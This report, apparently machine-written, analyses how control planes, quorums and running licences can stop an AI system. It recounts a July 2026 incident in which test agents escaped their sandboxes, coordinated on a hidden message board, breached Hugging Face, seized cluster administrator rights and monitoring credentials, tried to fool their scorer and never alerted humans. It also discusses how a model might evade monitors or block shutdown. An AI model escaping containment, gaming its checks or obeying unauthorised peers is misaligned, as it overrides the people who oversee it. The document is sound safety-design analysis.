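# Centralized, federated and quorum-based control planes when a capable AI or attacker tries to evade shutdown

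## What a control plane is and how the designs differ

A control plane is the part of a computer system that determines what runs, sets its configuration and permissions, and can stop it. The data plane does the work itself, such as running a model or serving users. The terms come from network routers, according to *Control planes and data planes*, part of a 2022 guide by Amazon's cloud business, AWS. A router's control plane creates and distributes rules for moving packets, and its data plane moves packets according to those rules. AWS divides most of its cloud services the same way. For example, the control plane launches a virtual machine, and the running machine is part of the data plane.

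The split matters for AI systems because an off switch usually sits in the control plane. Anyone who captures the control plane can block a shutdown, or shut down systems the owner wants to keep running. A single console that can stop everything at once is therefore both a safeguard and an obvious target for human attackers and for a capable AI system that acts to stay running. Engineers can spread the power to stop across organisations, sites or keyholders, and each approach makes some failures less likely and others more likely.

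### A cluster that runs a model

A company that runs a language model for its customers may run it on a cluster, a group of machines managed as one. Many such clusters use Kubernetes, open-source software for running programs across many computers. CNCF (2026), the foundation that hosts Kubernetes, found in its annual survey that 66% of organisations hosting generative AI models use Kubernetes for some or all of their inference (running trained models).

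Kubernetes' *Cluster Architecture* describes a control plane with four main parts. An API server receives requests from operators and programs. A database holds all the cluster's data, including the list of what should be running. A scheduler picks a machine for each new piece of work. Controllers compare the list with what is actually running and act on any difference. For example, if the list calls for ten copies of the model and only nine are running, a controller starts a tenth. Each worker machine also has a small agent, the kubelet, which keeps its assigned programs running and healthy.

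An operator who kills the model's process on one machine has probably achieved nothing, because the software will start it again unless the operator also changes the list of programs that should be running. The kubelet does not manage programs that Kubernetes did not create, so if someone (or the model itself) started a program on the machine by another route, an order through the control plane won't stop it.

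### What "shut it down" means

For this cluster, "shut it down" could mean ending the model's processes, revoking its credentials, cutting its network connection or cutting the power. Different people may control each of these actions.

Ending the processes frees the machines but leaves the model's files on disk, so the model can be restarted. It also leaves the model's credentials valid. These are the passwords, keys and tokens the model uses to read a database or send an email, and anyone who has copied them, including another copy of the model, can keep using them. Revoking credentials is also a control-plane task. *Appendix A* of the same AWS guide lists changing a password and attaching a policy to a role among the control-plane actions of AWS's identity service. An operator who has lost that control plane can no longer revoke permissions in the usual way.

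Cutting the network isolates a process without ending it. Operators can do this from outside the machines, which helps if they no longer trust what the machines report, but it may also block a later stop command. Cutting the power ends everything running on the machine, whatever the software does, but the shutdown may not last. AWS's *Static stability* explains that a virtual machine on AWS can start again after a reboot without the control plane.

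Heavy industry has long carried out shutdowns in stages. *Safety Instrumented Systems* (Lundteigen, 2026) describes oil and gas plants where a process shutdown system closes valves and stops rotating equipment but leaves the electricity on. A separate emergency system cuts the main power and, in the most severe events, also disconnects the backup supplies after a delay, leaving the facility without any power. To count as independent, each system needs its own sensors, logic and valves, so that a fault in one does not disable the others.

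How much a control plane can stop depends on where the activity is. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, grant that switching off is practical and effective for a model on known infrastructure, but they worry that stopping a component may not stop the process it takes part in. Other instances may carry on in other organisations, and people may already have acted on the model's outputs. A shutdown plan therefore has to settle what to stop and who can authorise it. Their argument is conceptual and gives no measured probabilities, but the distinction between component and process is sound and easy to check against a real deployment. Song, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *The Singapore Consensus*, a statement of research priorities from a conference of more than 100 participants, add that some tasks cannot simply stop, such as driving a car, where something else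 has to take over from the model.

### Blocked stops and forced stops

A shutdown can go wrong in two ways. In a blocked stop, something prevents a shutdown that should happen. In a forced stop, an error or attack causes a shutdown or wipe that should not happen.

Lundteigen's list of safe states suggests that a forced stop can itself do harm. An oil platform's safe state is to shut down, but an aircraft has to keep flying to the nearest airport, and a nuclear plant has to keep its cooling water moving. An airbag that goes off while someone is driving can cause a crash. By the same reasoning, a model that drafts advertising copy can be stopped at any moment with little harm, but one that dispatches ambulances cannot.

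Nuclear weapons pose the same problem in reverse, because the dangerous act is the one that somebody must authorise. The US Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety* requires that a weapon always detonate on its intended target when the President authorises it, and never otherwise. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2019) describes these two goals as in tension, and credits the political scientist Peter Feaver with naming this the "always/never" dilemma. Each nuclear-armed state balances the goals differently. Many use a two-person rule along the chain of command, yet several of them concentrate the legal authority to give the order.

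### Four ways to arrange control

Under centralized control, one authority, console or key can command the whole system. The Kubernetes cluster is centralized even though its control plane usually runs on several computers. The extra computers protect against breakdowns but not against someone who has stolen an administrator's credentials, because every computer accepts the same credentials. Lundteigen similarly notes that a standby industrial controller that takes over when the main one fails improves uptime, but that the pair still counts as a single controller for safety purposes.

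Under federated control, each organisation runs its own domain and accepts the others' credentials according to shared rules. Suppose three universities each own a cluster and let one another's researchers log in. No single administrator can stop all three clusters. But each university relies on the login services of the other two, and each of those services is a root of trust, meaning a key or authority that the rest of a system trusts without further proof. An intruder who takes over one login service can log in to the other universities' clusters as a legitimate researcher, with whatever rights the rules give visitors.

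Distributed control gives each site or unit a local controller that can act without a centre. Railway signalling works this way. Lundteigen describes how Norwegian railways divide the track between two stations into sections and control each one separately. A central operations centre requests train movements but has no authority to overrule the signalling system. Somebody who captured the centre could send bad requests, but the safety controllers would still check each one against the actual positions of trains and switches. The drawback is that when a local controller is wrong, the centre cannot force it to stop. In a company with several AI clusters, a local team could shut down its own site while headquarters was offline, but headquarters would depend on every local team or controller to shut down every site.

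Quorum control, or k-of-n control, lets an order take effect only when at least k of n keyholders approve it. A program could count the approvals, but then an attacker would only need to capture that program. Cryptography can enforce the count instead. *Time to Standardize Threshold Schemes for Cryptographic Primitives* (Brandão, Davidson and colleagues, 2019) shows how with a toy example in which any three of five friends can recover a secret number, but no two can. The secret is 6. A dealer hides it in the formula p(x) = 6 + 9x + 8x², where 9 and 8 are chosen at random, and keeps only the remainder after division by 11. Friend 1 gets p(1), friend 2 gets p(2), and so on, which makes the five shares 1, 1, 6, 5 and 9. Three points determine a curve of this kind, so any three friends can calculate p(0), the secret. Friends 1, 2 and 3 do it by computing 3×1 − 3×1 + 6 = 6. Two friends together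 learn nothing about the secret, because every possible value from 0 to 10 has a curve that fits both their shares.

This simple version is vulnerable when the three friends pool their shares, because the whole secret is then in one place and whoever controls that place has it. With threshold cryptography, each holder instead uses a share to compute part of a signature, and the parts combine into a valid signature without anyone assembling the key. Alternatively, every holder can keep a separate key, and the system can check which of them have signed. NIST's *Threshold Schemes for Cryptographic Primitives*, a 2019 report by the US standards agency, gives the example of an organisation that requires one signature from each of three groups of staff in different roles. NIST is still working on standards, and in September and October 2026 it held 24 preview talks on schemes for its first formal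 call.

Real systems mix these designs. A centralized cluster might require one approval for routine changes and three for deleting everything. Each member of a federation may run its own domain from a single console.

### Stop orders and running licences

The designs so far differ in who can give the order. A separate choice is what the system does when no order comes. Under a stop order, it runs until someone tells it to stop, whereas under a running licence it stops unless someone renews its permission to run.

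Cloud computing relies heavily on the stop order. AWS builds its services for static stability, which means that existing machines keep running normally when the control plane fails. This makes sense because control planes are more complicated than data planes and statistically more likely to fail, and customers do not want their websites to go down with them. But it is a liability for an AI system that ought to stop, because destroying the control plane, or just cutting the link to it, leaves the model running.

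Safety engineers more often choose the opposite default. Lundteigen defines a fail-safe device as one that enters its safe state on specific faults, such as a loss of power or of a sensor signal. A shutdown valve, for instance, may contain a spring that closes it if the power fails. The same faults also stop the plant when nothing else is wrong, which Lundteigen calls a consequence of putting safety ahead of production.

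A Norwegian railway signalling system from 1994 combines a running licence with a quorum. Two safety controllers must both actively send power towards the green light. If either detects that the conditions for a green light no longer hold, it removes its signal and the light goes out. More generally, if k of n keyholders must renew a licence, any n − k + 1 of them can stop the system by withholding renewal. If three of five must renew, it takes three to stop the system, the same number as under a three-of-five stop order. However, a keyholder who is asleep or cut off counts towards stopping the system under a licence, but towards keeping it running under a stop order.

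The length of the licence also involves a trade-off. If each renewal lasts 24 hours, an AI system can run for up to another day after its operators stop renewing, and an outage that prevents renewal for more than a day will stop a system that should have kept running. Shortening the licence to one hour reduces both the time a system can run after renewals stop and the length of outage the service can survive. A licence works only if some component reliably enforces its expiry, which is why some proposals would put that component in the chip.

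### Three adversaries

An outside intruder starts with no valid credentials and no place inside the system, but has time, tools and access to whatever the owner exposes to the internet. The intruder must first get something that the control plane accepts, such as an administrator's login. After that, the control plane may be unable to tell the intruder from the administrator. An intruder who wants to steal the model may want to keep it running and copy its weights, while a saboteur may want to force it to stop.

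An insider starts with valid credentials, knowledge of the procedures and perhaps a key to the building. Brandão and colleagues give the example of a compromised bank employee whose job is to digitally sign high-value transactions. Better passwords do not help, because the employee is supposed to have the password. The main attraction of a quorum is that it limits insiders by requiring more than one person's approval.

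An AI system running on the machines that a control plane manages starts in the data plane, without having to break in. It holds whatever credentials and tools its operators gave it, and Sienicki and Sienicki note that a system's technical access can exceed its authorisation. It may also influence a person who has the authority it lacks. Larger production clusters often reserve separate machines for the control plane, according to the Kubernetes documentation, but smaller ones might run it on the same machines as ordinary workloads, which puts a model much closer to the components that can shut it down.

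Unlike the humans, the AI system also depends on the machines that a shutdown would turn off. Unless it has a copy running elsewhere, it has to block the stop and keep it blocked. Song and colleagues treat systems that may "actively and strategically attempt to undermine control mechanisms" as a research problem separate from ordinary off switches, and the choice of default shows why. If the default is to keep running until a stop order arrives, such a system benefits from anything that blocks the order. Under a licence that must be renewed, blocked messages would lead to a shutdown instead, so the system would need a valid renewal or a way around the component that checks for one.

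These categories can overlap. An intruder with a stolen login has an insider's powers, and so does an AI system that obtains an administrator's credentials.

### The arithmetic of a quorum

Suppose five people hold keys to the cluster's off switch, and each has an independent 5% chance of being compromised by an adversary. A compromised holder refuses a stop when one is needed and approves one when it isn't. Honest holders are always reachable and always make the right decision. Both numbers are illustrative assumptions, chosen to make the pattern easy to see.

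With a single keyholder, each error has a probability of 5%. With five keyholders and k approvals required, a forced stop requires at least k compromised holders. A blocked stop requires at least 5 − k + 1, which leaves fewer than k honest holders to approve the stop. The chance that exactly j of the five are compromised is C(5, j) × 0.05^j × 0.95^(5−j), where C(5, j) is the number of ways to pick j people out of five. For three-of-five, the chances of exactly three, four and five compromised holders are 0.113%, 0.003% and 0.00003%, which add up to about 0.12%. The last two columns of the table add a shared flaw, discussed below.

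| Approvals needed | Blocked stop | Forced stop | Blocked, with a 1% shared flaw | Forced, with a 1% shared flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 5% | 5% | 6.0% | 6.0% |
| 1 of 5 | 0.00003% | 22.6% | 1.0% | 23.4% |
| 2 of 5 | 0.003% | 2.3% | 1.0% | 3.2% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.12% | 0.12% | 1.1% | 1.1% |
| 4 of 5 | 2.3% | 0.003% | 3.2% | 1.0% |
| 5 of 5 | 22.6% | 0.00003% | 23.4% | 1.0% |

Requiring only one of five keyholders to approve a stop makes a blocked stop almost impossible, but makes a forced stop more than four times as likely as with a single keyholder. Requiring all five reverses these effects. According to NIST's report, up to k − 1 compromised holders in a k-of-n signature scheme learn nothing about the signing key, and the scheme can at best survive n − k holders who refuse to take part. These two tolerances add up to n − 1, which is four for five keyholders. Raising k by one therefore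 protects against one more compromised holder forcing a stop, but one fewer holder blocking it by refusing.

Still, three-of-five makes both errors about 43 times less likely than a single keyholder does. Adding keyholders can therefore reduce both errors at once, and the trade-off is in choosing k. Whether three is the right number depends on how bad each error is. If occasions for the two errors are equally common, two-of-five becomes the better choice once a blocked stop is more than 19 times as bad as a forced one (0.95 / 0.05 = 19). Somebody who thinks a blocked stop could mean losing control of a dangerous AI system will readily accept that it is that much worse, but somebody who runs a hospital's systems may not.

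Honest holders won't always be reachable, although the calculation assumes they are. People travel, sleep and lose keys, and each absence makes a stop order easier to block. The calculation also assumes that everyone agrees on which holders have approved, which is hard to achieve when some participants lie.

The most fragile assumption is that the keyholders are independent. A common-cause failure is one flaw or event that defeats several supposedly independent parts at once. All five keyholders might use the same model of security key, or rely on the same company to manage their laptops. When the adversary is an AI system, they might all judge the situation from one dashboard that the system can write to. Sienicki and Sienicki observe that seemingly separate safeguards may fail together if they share communications, infrastructure or information sources, so the number of safeguards is a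 poor measure of protection.

If there is also a 1% chance of a flaw that gives the adversary control of all five keyholders at once, the probability of each error under three-of-five rises to 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.00116, or about 1.1%. This total is nearly ten times the earlier figure, and about 90% of it comes from the shared flaw. Adding keyholders barely helps, since a four-of-seven quorum cuts the independent part from 0.12% to 0.02% but the total only from 1.11% to 1.02%. Halving the chance of the shared flaw, with the original five keyholders, lowers the total to about 0.6%.

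Under these assumptions, effort is better spent making the keyholders different from one another than recruiting more of them. NIST describes threshold systems that spread their components across locations and operators and use different operating systems and vendors. Such diversity is expensive and tends to decline over time. Norwegian railways once explicitly required independent teams to write separate software for the two signalling controllers from a shared specification. Lundteigen reports that the more common practice now is to run the same program on both controllers and invert the outputs on one of them.

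## The OpenAI agents incident of July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their isolated environment, entered the systems of Hugging Face (a company that hosts AI models and datasets) and gained administrator control of a cluster in OpenAI's own research environment. OpenAI owned the machines and the models and was running the test, so in principle it could have ended the runs at any point. It began ending them on July 19, 22 days after a security alert first led its staff to the agents.

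Each agent was a copy of a language model with a task, some tools and a computer to work on. The task came from ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can find and use security flaws in software. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and some came from GPT-5.6 Sol, which it has released. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure what the models could do without them.

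Most public information about the response comes from a technical report that OpenAI published in August 2026. The outside research groups METR and Redwood Research also studied the agents' behaviour, but METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) excluded OpenAI's own investigation and planned remedies. The dates of OpenAI's decisions therefore come largely from OpenAI's own account.

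### Two decisions to carry on

On June 27 a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity inside its research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using a shared internal service as a message board and to move through the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to be stopped.

OpenAI does not explain that advice. One plausible reason is that a test of hacking ability is supposed to produce activity that looks like hacking, so tracing the alert to the test may have been reassuring. But tracing it there did not show whether the agents were still within the test's limits.

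A week later the shared service broke down under the volume of agent activity. Responders investigating the outage on July 5 found that agents had gained administrator-level access to the service. The responders took it offline and revoked the agents' credentials. OpenAI rebuilt the service, closed the route it knew about and resumed its cybersecurity evaluations on July 7, but by July 8 agents were back on the internet.

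An internal team at OpenAI already had some of the missing information. In late May, it had seen an agent using a message board and instances of forbidden internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders who handled the July 5 incident did not know about the message board or understand why the communication mattered. They treated the problem as a compromised service. Repairing the service was reasonable on that view, but it did not adequately address whether these agents should be running at all.

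Greg Casar, a Democratic member of the US House of Representatives, complained in a letter to OpenAI's chief executive that after both alerts "evaluations were allowed to continue" (Casar, 2026). He is right about June 27, but there was a short interruption after July 5. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some of the early signals could have led to an earlier response.

As far as the published record shows, nobody ordered a shutdown, so there was no order for a person to countermand or an agent to intercept. The failure therefore does not fit neatly under either a blocked stop or a forced stop. A quorum would not have helped, but letting any one of several informed people stop the run might have, provided that the team from May was among them. A rule that a run stops after a serious alert unless somebody can justify continuing it might also have helped, and OpenAI later adopted something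 close to this.

### How isolated runs came to work together

OpenAI meant the agents to work alone. METR describes experiments that launched tens of thousands of them, each in its own sandbox, a computing environment with restricted outside access. But all the agents got the software they needed from the same internal service, which did not keep its users' activity separate. An agent could therefore notice that others were running at the same time, and once agents realised this, they began leaving one another messages.

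According to METR, about 1,200 agents used the main message board in July and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. Around 700 of them later joined the attack on Hugging Face.

Before the July 5 response, OpenAI had given many research workloads the same credential for the service, which weakened the separation further. If thousands of runs share a credential, the service cannot use it to tell them apart, and an operator cannot revoke it for one run without revoking it for all. OpenAI removed the shared credential from new workloads on July 5 and 6, but the agents still shared the service itself, and a new message board appeared on July 8.

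As a hypothetical example, suppose 1,000 agents each have a 0.1% chance of finding a way out of their sandbox. If they are truly isolated, one will escape on average. If any agent that finds a way out can tell all the others, and they all use it, there is about a 63% chance (1 − 0.999^1000) that all 1,000 will escape. The expected number of escapes rises from one to about 630, although no individual agent has become more capable. The shared service was therefore a potential source of common-cause failure for thousands of seemingly separate sandboxes.

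The message board also outlasted individual runs, so an agent could leave notes, credentials or access for agents that started later. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that on July 19 a different internal model, in a separate test, regained administrator access with material that earlier agents had left. Stopping the original run would not have removed that material.

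Some of the communication may have taken place on a website that OpenAI did not control. A letter from the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) cites researchers who found nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website, from agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's and used the site for weeks. That self-identification is weak evidence of who wrote the posts. If they did come from OpenAI's agents, OpenAI could cut the agents' access to the website but could not take it offline, as it had taken its own service offline.

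### Hugging Face could lock the agents out but not stop them

The main intrusion into Hugging Face took place between July 11 and July 13. The agents ran their own code on 41 of its production servers, took full control of at least one and downloaded four private code repositories, Axios reports. Hugging Face noticed before OpenAI did. Hugging Face's security team and AI agents detected and stopped the activity, according to OpenAI's first statement as quoted in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation*. Stopping it took two days from detection, according to a Wall Street Journal account summarised in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*.

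METR found that the agents' activity wound down after many of their runs ended early on July 12, so Hugging Face probably does not deserve all the credit for ending the attack. METR could not establish why so many runs had ended. They may have reached a preset limit. If so, that limit worked like a crude running licence and did more to contain the agents than any order OpenAI had given by then.

Hugging Face knew it was under attack and could replace its credentials and shut the intruder out, but it did not know who the intruder was and could not reach the machines where the agents ran. OpenAI could have switched the agents off but did not know about the attack. According to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, OpenAI learned of its agents' role only about a week after the breach.

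Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion publicly on July 16. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked whether the breach had affected its data. On July 20, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere, which linked the agents to the intrusion. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials during its own response. It had also found the address of OpenAI's internal service while investigating. OpenAI announced its involvement on July 21.

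### From the alert to the last copy

The alert that finally led to a shutdown came at 12:03 UTC on July 19 and concerned OpenAI's own network. Nobody at the company had yet linked it to Hugging Face. Responders began stopping the active ExploitGym runs at 17:37, five hours and 34 minutes later.

At 14:43, according to OpenAI's timeline, the agents began reading stored secrets (956 by Axios's count), including credentials for sensors belonging to OpenAI's monitoring tool. Later that afternoon they gained administrator control of the research cluster, which ran on Kubernetes. This let them change the list of what should be running on the cluster, so they had moved from the data plane into the control plane of the environment that contained them.

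In the first hours of July 20, responders stopped six workloads that the agents had started on the cluster and removed 22 administrator accounts they had created. OpenAI also reinstalled the machines it knew were compromised and began to rebuild the whole cluster. A full rebuild is expensive but hard to avoid once an intruder has held administrator rights, because the cluster's own records of what is running may no longer be reliable.

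Stopping the models required further steps after the test was stopped. The table lists the main decisions in OpenAI's account and what each left running or able to run.

| Date | Decision | What could still run |
|---|---|---|
| June 27 | On-call staff advise against stopping the evaluation | The evaluation |
| July 5 | Responders take the shared service offline and revoke the agents' credentials | The models, once the service is back |
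| July 7 | Cybersecurity evaluations resume | The evaluations, on a rebuilt service |
| July 19 | Responders begin to stop active runs | New launches of the same evaluation |
| July 20 | OpenAI blocks all new launches of the evaluation | Other work using the same model family |
| July 23 | Staff report all workloads of the model family shut down, and OpenAI locks down the weights | A copy that nobody had yet identified |
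| July 25 | OpenAI ends all training and inference of the main model and its derivatives | The same unidentified copy |
| July 29 | OpenAI finds and shuts down that copy | No known copy |

The copy in the last rows was a checkpoint, a saved version of a model from some point in its training. It had little traffic, which may be why nobody noticed it. There is no sign that it did any harm or that an agent had hidden it. OpenAI had full authority over all its models, but central control can only stop models that the people in charge know about, and OpenAI needed ten days from the alert to find the last one in the family.

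OpenAI also stopped much work unrelated to the attack. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that, immediately after the incident, the company paused frontier models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. Staff then reviewed the workloads one at a time to decide which could resume. The company also paused reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) for two weeks on the latest models it planned to deploy, and its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in late August. A research laboratory can tolerate such interruptions more easily than a hospital could.

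### The agents were trying to pass a test

The agents were pursuing their test tasks, and OpenAI's report does not describe any attempt to avoid shutdown. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved, and some of those 198 may be impossible. They made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI found attempts to deceive the scorer but little evidence of attempts to thwart human reviewers.

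This limits what the incident can show about an AI system that tries to keep running. METR's study can't independently confirm what happened on the most relevant day either, because it covered events only up to July 13 and excluded the later compromise of OpenAI's infrastructure. The incident provides stronger evidence about access, because the agents acquired administrator rights over a cluster and credentials for a monitoring tool while working towards something else. Both would be useful to an agent trying to avoid being stopped.

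According to OpenAI's account of the message board, one agent hesitated before running code on Hugging Face's systems, reasoning that it had no permission to harm real infrastructure. Another agent, which had no authority to approve the action, then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated this as authorisation and went ahead, in effect accepting a new root of trust because a message looked like an order. Other agents declined to take part and some objected on the board, but none alerted a human, according to Casar.

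OpenAI now plans to train models to distrust unauthorised instructions, and to reward them for asking for clarification or stopping safely when a task is broken. This could prevent some incidents, but it is a poor substitute for an external stop, which is needed in part for cases where the training has failed.

### Central decisions and independent controls

As remedies, OpenAI is centralizing incident response so that it is clear who decides, while making its technical controls more independent of one another so that one flaw does not defeat them all.

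OpenAI says it will define which signs of misbehaviour require escalation, which teams must respond, and who may pause or end a run, isolate systems and approve a restart. Restart approval deserves as much attention as the other powers, because the agents reached Hugging Face after the July 7 restart. A company could reasonably let any one responder stop a run but require several people to approve restarting it. OpenAI does not say how many people must approve a restart.

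OpenAI also has a new monitoring system that examines the models' actions and their chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after the system detects worrying activity. For the most severe alerts, OpenAI pages its safety, security and research teams and expects them to pause the activity if they cannot conclusively establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false.

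If the second half of this rule had applied to the July 19 alert, the deadline for a pause would have been 12:33, more than two hours before the agents began reading the stored secrets. The rule might have made an even larger difference on June 27, when responders confirmed that the activity was real but judged that it could continue. The new rule requires a pause after a confirmed violation of a critical security boundary, though it is uncertain whether the responders would have classed the June alert as that severe.

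People may also fail to answer a page, and OpenAI is working on infrastructure to end an evaluation automatically if they don't respond within a short time. It told lawmakers in a letter that it was developing "automated shutdown capabilities" (Reuters, *OpenAI Building 'Automated Shutdown' Capabilities For AI Tools, Letter To Lawmakers Says*, 2026), and it says its end goal is fully autonomous shutdown for severe problems. Some lawmakers also wanted a switch outside the company, and had proposed an AI Kill Switch Act within days of the disclosure (Reuters, *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'*, 2026).

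Automatic termination works partly like a running licence, because the run stops if the responders don't answer an alert. But the countdown starts only when the monitor raises an alert, so an agent that disabled the monitor, or learned to stay below its threshold, could keep running. To close that gap, the run would also have to stop whenever the monitor failed to confirm that it was working. OpenAI plans automated probes that regularly test its detection systems, which should at least shorten the time that a broken monitor goes unnoticed.

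It is hard to judge how much the monitor would have caught in July. OpenAI's existing chain-of-thought monitors were not running on these evaluations. The company says its current system would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But OpenAI improved its monitors during the investigation specifically to recognise the behaviour seen in this incident, and the next incident may look different. Blumenthal's letter, which Capitol Releases also carries, says OpenAI described its newer GPT-6 Astra as "less monitorable" when it launched the model in September. Monitoring also takes roughly 20% of the computing power spent on running the models it watches.

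This is a good reason for the second direction. In its report, OpenAI calls for several overlapping and independent controls for each security objective, because it assumes that models may find unknown flaws and attack the control environment itself. For example, high-risk workloads are to have network isolation both at the sandbox and in the surrounding cluster, and measures to keep a compromised workload from changing its own network limits. OpenAI removed the shared software service from the affected research environment and says it is removing other potentially vulnerable shared services.

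Controls that are independent on paper may still have something in common, as the sandboxes did. OpenAI expects AI models to do most of its security work soon, including defending against other models. If the model that monitors a run resembles the model under test, the two might share blind spots, and a message that misleads one might also mislead the other. Using different models for the two jobs would be like giving keyholders different makes of security key.

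OpenAI is building a company-wide tool for halting evaluations by workload, agent type or task, which would have been very useful in July. The tool will also have power over a large part of the company's research, and human intruders have used similar consoles against their owners. OpenAI could tolerate an attacker stopping some evaluations. The greater danger is that agents take over the tool and block a stop, so responders need a way to cut the network or power without using it.

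### What current models can reach

The models have improved since July. In April 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the institute's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. On December 1 the institute published results from Zero Energy, a much harder simulated network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra compromised it in every completed run without human help, according to the institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

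GPT-6.2 Astra had 12 such runs and GPT-6 Astra had 11. The median time was 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra and 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra, and the median cost was $168 and $429 respectively (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). The security firm SpecterOps helped build the network, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

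The conditions favoured the models. As Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains, the institute had switched off the cyber safeguards, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave the model a head start. The disabled safeguards matter less for a developer's internal tests, where they may be off anyway, as they were in July. The lack of defenders matters more, because fifteen hours is a long time for an intruder to go unnoticed on a well-monitored network, and a responder who noticed after three hours could have ended the attempt.

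Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* also suggests that limits remain. On a set of tests that use real software and hardware, GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges and 39% of the hard ones, but none at the highest level, Elite. GPT-5.6 Sol had solved 14% and 17%, and also no Elite challenges.

GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at Zero Energy too, yet agents running that model took part in the July intrusion. They had help from the internal research model, which carried out most of the intrusion, and from a message board where other agents had posted their discoveries. Testing one model alone can therefore underestimate what agents can reach when they share what they find. According to Axios, Anthropic and Meta disclosed in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack that their models had also broken into real systems during tests.

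GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run against Zero Energy took five hours and 18 minutes. On July 19, OpenAI took five hours and 34 minutes to get from the alert to the first stopped run. The comparison is rough because the networks were different and the model had a head start. But if a shutdown takes an afternoon, the owner can no longer assume they will still control the control plane when it finishes.

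## Management consoles turned against their owners: Stryker and Cloud One

The company-wide halting tool that OpenAI is building would resemble the device-management consoles that many large employers already use to configure, update and erase staff laptops and phones remotely. In March 2026, intruders used one to erase tens of thousands of devices at Stryker, an American maker of surgical tools, implants and hospital beds. In November, news reports described a break-in at Cloud One, the US Air Force's main cloud platform. Most of the reported disruption came from the Air Force's own precautions.

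### What the console is for

Stryker used Microsoft Intune, a cloud service that Krebs on Security (2026) describes as a single web-based console for monitoring and controlling devices regardless of location. Administrators use it to install apps and enforce security settings. The console is a control plane, and the laptops and phones people work on are its data plane.

Intune also has a remote-wipe command. Sawyer (2025), in *What's new in Microsoft Intune*, a post on Microsoft's blog, says that commands like this reduce data leaks when a device is lost or stolen and speed up preparing a device for its next user. A wipe has to work from a distance and without the consent of whoever holds the device, since a thief would not consent. An off switch for an AI system needs the same property. But this property also means that an honest employee can't refuse a wipe that the wrong person has ordered,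 and Sawyer warned that these commands could cause problems if used by mistake or maliciously.

A wipe is also harder to reverse than most shutdowns. A laptop that loses power keeps its files and can restart, but someone has to set up a wiped laptop from scratch, and any files without a backup are gone.

### Three hours on March 11

By March 11, 2026, intruders held administrator rights over Stryker's Microsoft systems. They wiped nearly 80,000 devices between 05:00 and 08:00 UTC (1 to 4 a.m. at Stryker's Michigan headquarters), according to a BleepingComputer report cited in *Attack on Stryker’s Microsoft environment wiped employee devices without malware* (Paganini, 2026). The number comes from one unnamed source, and Stryker gave no count in its public updates.

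Handala, the group that claimed responsibility, gave a much larger number of more than 200,000 servers, phones and other systems. It also said it had forced Stryker to close offices in 79 countries. According to Krebs on Security, Stryker's website listed employees in only 61 countries, which is a reason to doubt the group's other numbers too. Stryker's website also gave a workforce of 56,000, so 80,000 devices would be about 1.4 per employee and 200,000 about 3.6. Handala's inclusion of servers might explain part of the gap, but the group also had a motive to exaggerate because it wants to intimidate its targets.

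Handala also claimed to have copied 50 terabytes of data, but Stryker said investigators had found no indication of this, according to McCann's *Stryker Cyberattackers Used Microsoft Intune to Wipe Thousands of Devices* (2026). The security firm Palo Alto Networks links Handala to Iran's intelligence ministry, but on the day of the attack neither Stryker nor any cybersecurity agency had confirmed an Iranian role, according to Bloomberg's *Cyberattack Hits Stryker; Pro-Iran Group Claims Credit* (2026).

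The wipe command was authorised. McCann writes that analysts stressed the intruders had obtained administrator access and used Intune's existing functions, rather than breaking Intune itself. The intruders could therefore use Stryker's off switch as Microsoft had designed it to force a stop. A faster wipe, or one harder to resist, would have made the attack worse. An error can have a similar effect without an attacker, as Google's cloud outage of June 2025 showed.

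The speed of the wipes left people little time to respond. If the wipes went out at an even pace, the intruders erased about 440 devices a minute. OpenAI's new targets allow 30 minutes to raise an alert and another 30 to decide on a pause. At this pace, the intruders would have wiped about 27,000 devices in that hour. Monitoring could have limited the damage, but only a check before the command took effect could have prevented it.

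Stryker's staff could defend their devices only crudely, by cutting them off from the control plane. Reddit users who said they worked there reported instructions to uninstall Intune urgently, and Bloomberg reported that the company had told employees to avoid connecting. A thief would also cut off a stolen laptop to keep it, and an AI system might do the same to avoid a stop order, but at Stryker the legitimate owner needed to do it. Any way of escaping the console's control that protects a device from a wrongful wipe also blocks a legitimate one, so an owner who removes every such escape is relying heavily on nobody else getting into the console.

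### What stopped and what kept working

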